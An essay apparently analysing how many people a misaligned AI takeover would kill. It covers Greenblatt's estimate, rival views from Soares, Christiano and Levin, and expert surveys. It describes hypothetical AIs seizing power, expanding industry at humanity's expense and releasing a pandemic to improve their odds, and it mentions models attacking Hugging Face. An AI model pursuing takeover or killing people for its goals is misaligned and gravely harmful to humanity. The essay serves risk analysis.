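A patient AI loses 17 trillionths of what it wants by waiting a month. An impatient AI that valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose 0.9 per cent, or about 500 million times as much. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less to gain from a takeover that took years, and would be more likely to accept a deal from people instead.

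*Competition.* An AI that paused while its rivals kept expanding could lose far more than a few trillionths of the universe. AIs will also design their successors, and over many generations of competition, a concern for people that brings no advantage might disappear.

An AI might sincerely prefer that people live but neglect to arrange it. People and organisations are similarly bad at looking after things that matter to them only very slightly and have little to do with their main work. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is unlikely, partly because an AI running an enormous industrial expansion would be better able than a person to handle small matters.

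*A wish to do harm.* An AI might want something from people that is as bad as death or worse. Trade could make this more likely. If distant civilisations would trade to keep people alive, someone might threaten to hurt people to get better terms.

A small motive to spare people would do even less to prevent killing during the takeover itself. Suppose that killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent. The AI would value that percentage point about 600 million times as much as avoiding a month's delay. An AI willing to wait a month to spare humanity might therefore still release a pandemic to improve its odds. Greenblatt thinks that only a much stronger concern for people would greatly reduce these deaths.

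### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 Greenblatt combined these considerations into a rough estimate of what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but readers can see from his numbers what the conclusion depends on.

He first estimates the risk from industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive fails for one of the reasons above. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people are safe from the AI's industry. He also thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of these obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent. Some AIs may also not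 want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

An active wish to kill or drastically alter people adds 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and the struggle for power adds about 5. The total is 24, which he rounds to 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

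0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or about half.

Changing the numbers one at a time shows which matters most. Greenblatt thinks an AI with full power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, and he gives the same 15 per cent chance to industrial extinction and to the AI having no such motive. The table assumes that these two chances change together and that the three causes are independent, which makes its starting figure slightly lower than his.

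| Change | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The chance that an active wish to harm kills everyone doubles to 8% | 26% |
| The chance that the struggle for power kills everyone doubles to 10% | 27% |
| Industry kills everyone whenever it kills a large fraction (25%) | 32% |
| The chance of a motive to spare people falls from 85% to 50% | 54% |
| The chance of a motive to spare people falls from 85% to 15% | 86% |

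The chance that the AI has some motive to spare people matters far more than anything else. The last row isn't extreme, because the commenter who proposed the points scale for lives and stars put this chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. That commenter accepted the general structure of Greenblatt's argument, and their disagreement was almost entirely about this number.

The expected number of deaths is more sensitive to violence during the takeover. If the takeover killed half of humanity on average instead of a quarter, and the other causes of death stayed the same, the expected death toll would rise from about half of humanity to about two thirds.

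Greenblatt doesn't defend the 85 per cent in detail in his notes, but he later split it into parts. He gave about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so, provided that it cared about trade without contact and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these conditions always held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 per cent. If the conditions held only half the time, the chance would be 59 per cent. Greenblatt accepts that the two motives are correlated, which would lower the figure further. His optimism therefore depends heavily on a theory of trade that Soares doesn't believe in and that nobody has tested.

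His estimates have also changed. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered this to 20 per cent. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent. It is reasonable to revise estimates in response to new arguments, but given these changes, we probably shouldn't attach much meaning to differences of ten points.

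### Who counts as a survivor

People disagree about survival partly because they define it differently. Greenblatt counts people in shelters as alive, even if the rest of the biosphere is gone. He also counts uploads (digital copies of people's brains running on computers) if the people consented or would accept the upload on reflection. He counts an upload as a death if the person would reject it on reflection or if the copy stays switched off forever. He also counts it as death if an AI changes someone so drastically that they become a very different person. By his definition, extinction requires that the takeover cause everyone's death, in this sense, within 300 years.

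These choices affect the estimate less than we might expect. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would take at most about a thousand times the resources needed to upload them, and possibly no more, because the AI would have to round people up in either case. Christiano agrees that the difference between uploading and physical survival matters if the AI would use only a trillionth of its resources on people, but he thinks their bodies could survive as well if it would use a billionth.

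Soares uses a stricter standard for survival. If an AI destroyed people's bodies and later ran copies of their brains in an alien zoo, he would say it had killed them, and he thinks most people would agree. He would also call it killing if the AI replaced humanity with an improved imitation. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brains and sell them to aliens, so he and Greenblatt could expect the same event and still disagree about whether anyone survived it.

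Soares accepts that people confined to the solar system with primitive technology would still be alive, though he thinks this outcome is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar future, in which an AI keeps some happy humans in a terrarium. They would call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have filled the stars with life, but they don't call it extinction.

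## How likely are mass death and extinction thought to be, and does the difference matter?

Greenblatt's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance of extinction assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, so it has to be multiplied by the chance of a takeover to get the overall chance of extinction by this route. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, their estimates imply about a 9 per cent chance (0.35 × 0.25) of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction, and an expected death toll of about 18 per cent of humanity (0.35 × 0.5). In most surveys, respondents estimate an overall chance directly, but the surveys differ in what they count.

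### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, made separate forecasts for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and for catastrophes that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

The tournament brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The all-cause medians below come from the organisers' announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The expert figures for AI come from the AI specialists only.

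| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was roughly four to six times as likely as extinction by AI. The two groups' estimates differed by an even larger factor. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

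A follow-up in 2023, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60 per cent of humanity dying within five years, the medians rose to 32 and 1 per cent. One commenter objected that the project's definition of existential catastrophe left out some central cases, such as AIs that violently seized the world and killed billions but left many others alive.

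### Two outcomes in one question

Most later surveys don't separate the outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. In answer to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

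Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and disempowerment without extinction no chance would answer 5 per cent, and so would someone who gives them 0.1 and 4.9 per cent. Nobody can work out the chance of extinction alone from these answers, though newspapers often report the median as the chance that AI will wipe us out.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers who work on existential risk answered a similar question about the period before 2100. Their median answer was 25 per cent and their mean was 34 per cent. Among those who explained their answers, one put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind existed. So these respondents were partly answering different questions.

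The same confusion affects individual estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe over a century, which is a broader category. The same paper reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5 per cent chance, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. That is closer to an extinction estimate, although it still includes outcomes in which some people survive.

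### The 2026 expert panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

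| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts assume a certain speed of AI progress but don't assume a takeover. A catastrophe could count even if no AI took power, while a takeover that killed few people wouldn't. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything on this scale happened.

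The institute published no extinction forecast from this round. If experts still thought extinction a quarter as likely as catastrophe, as they did in 2022, their 10 per cent for catastrophe would imply about 2.5 per cent for extinction. But that ratio is four years old, and it compares the medians of two separate questions.

### Dalrymple, Levin and Christiano

In January 2026, David Dalrymple put the chance of extinction specifically at 5–8 per cent, far below his earlier estimate. The figure isn't conditional on a takeover. According to Transformer, he changed his mind partly because current models had turned out better aligned than he had expected, which made him more hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. He made the estimate six months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

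The researcher John Clark Levin thinks a hostile superintelligence would probably kill almost everyone or almost no one. He gives a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent do. These numbers don't assume a takeover. He says that if one happened, the expected death toll would be about 89 per cent. We can reproduce this if the first two groups contain all the takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the second:

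(0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50%) / 0.37 ≈ 89%

Levin's main reason is that people would resist desperately if the oceans were about to boil, and would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths soar. He compares the result to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

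The argument about resistance works well against Greenblatt's milder scenarios, in which industry kills a large share of people and the rest survive. But an AI far stronger than humanity could defeat any resistance without killing the people who resisted. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because passengers in a crash experience much the same forces, whereas people live in very different places, which RAND found made them hard to kill off. Levin's 29 per cent includes scenarios with survivors in a zoo, so it is not purely an estimate of extinction.

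Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable.

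A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He expects developers to lose control of AI systems at some point if the systems improve very quickly. Slowing down at that stage would be hard because thieves could steal the models or the methods behind them and continue the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that he cited hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

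Christiano and Dalrymple were estimating different things, so Christiano may not be as much more pessimistic as he sounds. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover would have a one-in-four chance of causing extinction, an 8 per cent chance of extinction by this route would imply a 32 per cent chance of takeover.

### Why these numbers are weak evidence

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and we will never be able to score a forecast of it that comes true. Survival wouldn't tell us much about whose forecast was better, either. If one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent, survival to 2100 would favour the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1 (99 per cent to 90 per cent).

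The answers also depend on how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. In their clearest example, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every job only by 2116. These are nearly the same achievement, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap of almost 70 years.

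The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a question adapted from the AI researchers' survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But surveying people who know less about the subject doesn't necessarily produce better estimates. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

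A median can also hide disagreement. The middle 90 per cent of the AI researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

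Forecasts about AI have also gone out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among experts on its panel who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity by 2040 rose from 38 to 53 per cent in nine months. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This suggests giving more weight to the panel's forecasts for rapid progress. However, the experts could underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how many people it will kill.

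Finally, the risk depends on what people do about it. Christiano hopes that governments will slow AI development, which would make his estimate of even odds too high. If his warning helped bring that about and no takeover happened, that wouldn't show he was wrong to give it.

### Ninety-nine per cent or everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument that extinction is much worse than near-extinction. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, so the survivors of the first war might have almost all of human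 history ahead of them.

His argument applies directly to a failed takeover that kills 99 per cent of humanity but leaves the survivors free to rebuild. Its implications for a successful takeover are less clear, since any survivors would live under an AI they could never remove. Many people who worry about the long-term future therefore think losing control is the main harm, whether or not anyone survives. Soares and Greenblatt disagree about how many people would die, but they agree that a takeover would permanently disempower humanity and probably make the future much worse.

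But Parfit's argument depends only on humanity's future on Earth. If an AI let people keep the Earth, they could have a billion years of friendship, art and science, even with no say over anything else. That future would be about as bad as extinction only if self-government matters enormously or if most of the possible value lies in the rest of the universe. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive might reject both ideas, and would mostly want to know how many of them will die.

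### Would it change what anyone should do?

Greenblatt thinks the death toll from an AI takeover should seldom affect people's decisions. On typical views, he says, it wouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people on average, or whether the chance of extinction after one was 10 or 90 per cent. A takeover would be terrible either way, and the same measures would help to prevent it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. People could support that without agreeing on whether anyone would survive a takeover.

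The death toll can still change the decision for someone who counts only the lives of people now alive. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point, and advanced AI would eventually prevent all deaths from disease and old age. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the population, so the pause might lead to up to that many deaths. If a takeover killed 25 per cent of people on average, the pause would save an expected 0.25 per cent and do more harm than good. If it killed 90 per cent, the pause would save 0.9 per cent and be worthwhile. These numbers are invented and very favourable to AI, but they show the decision changing within the range Greenblatt considers unimportant. The decision wouldn't change for someone who thought losing control was itself as bad as mass death.

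The difference also matters when choosing between safety measures. Better defences against pandemics, for example, might save many lives without doing much to prevent a takeover.

### What to tell the public

In a comment on Soares's 2023 essay, Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the long-term effects of AI, gave another reason to care about the difference. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who will control distant galaxies. If AI is not almost certain to kill everyone, telling people that it is would mislead them about what they care about most, and the speaker's sincere worry about something else would not excuse it. Shulman compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. He added that because the claim about AI is so persuasive, people who make it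 should be especially careful to check that they have good reasons for it.

Soares sincerely thinks that death is by far the most likely outcome. In 2025 he told Greenblatt that possibilities such as AIs selling copies of people to aliens were too exotic, and too much like death, to need a caveat when explaining the basic danger, though he was happy to acknowledge that others found them likely. Omitting the caveat is reasonable for the alien scenario, but Christiano and Greenblatt also disagree with him because they think an AI might spare people if it cares about them slightly.

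News coverage often blurs the distinction even when the speaker has been careful. In September 2026 Semafor ran Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, which quoted Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The same month, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* was about extinction, though "could" leaves it unclear whether the 10 per cent is the chance of everyone dying or of AI becoming able to kill them. The subtitle of Wells's article on the Toronto lectures includes the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us", but Christiano had told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. The most likely cause of death can have a probability well below half, and a roughly even chance of takeover, followed by a "reasonably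 likely" chance of many deaths, doesn't make it probable that most people will die.
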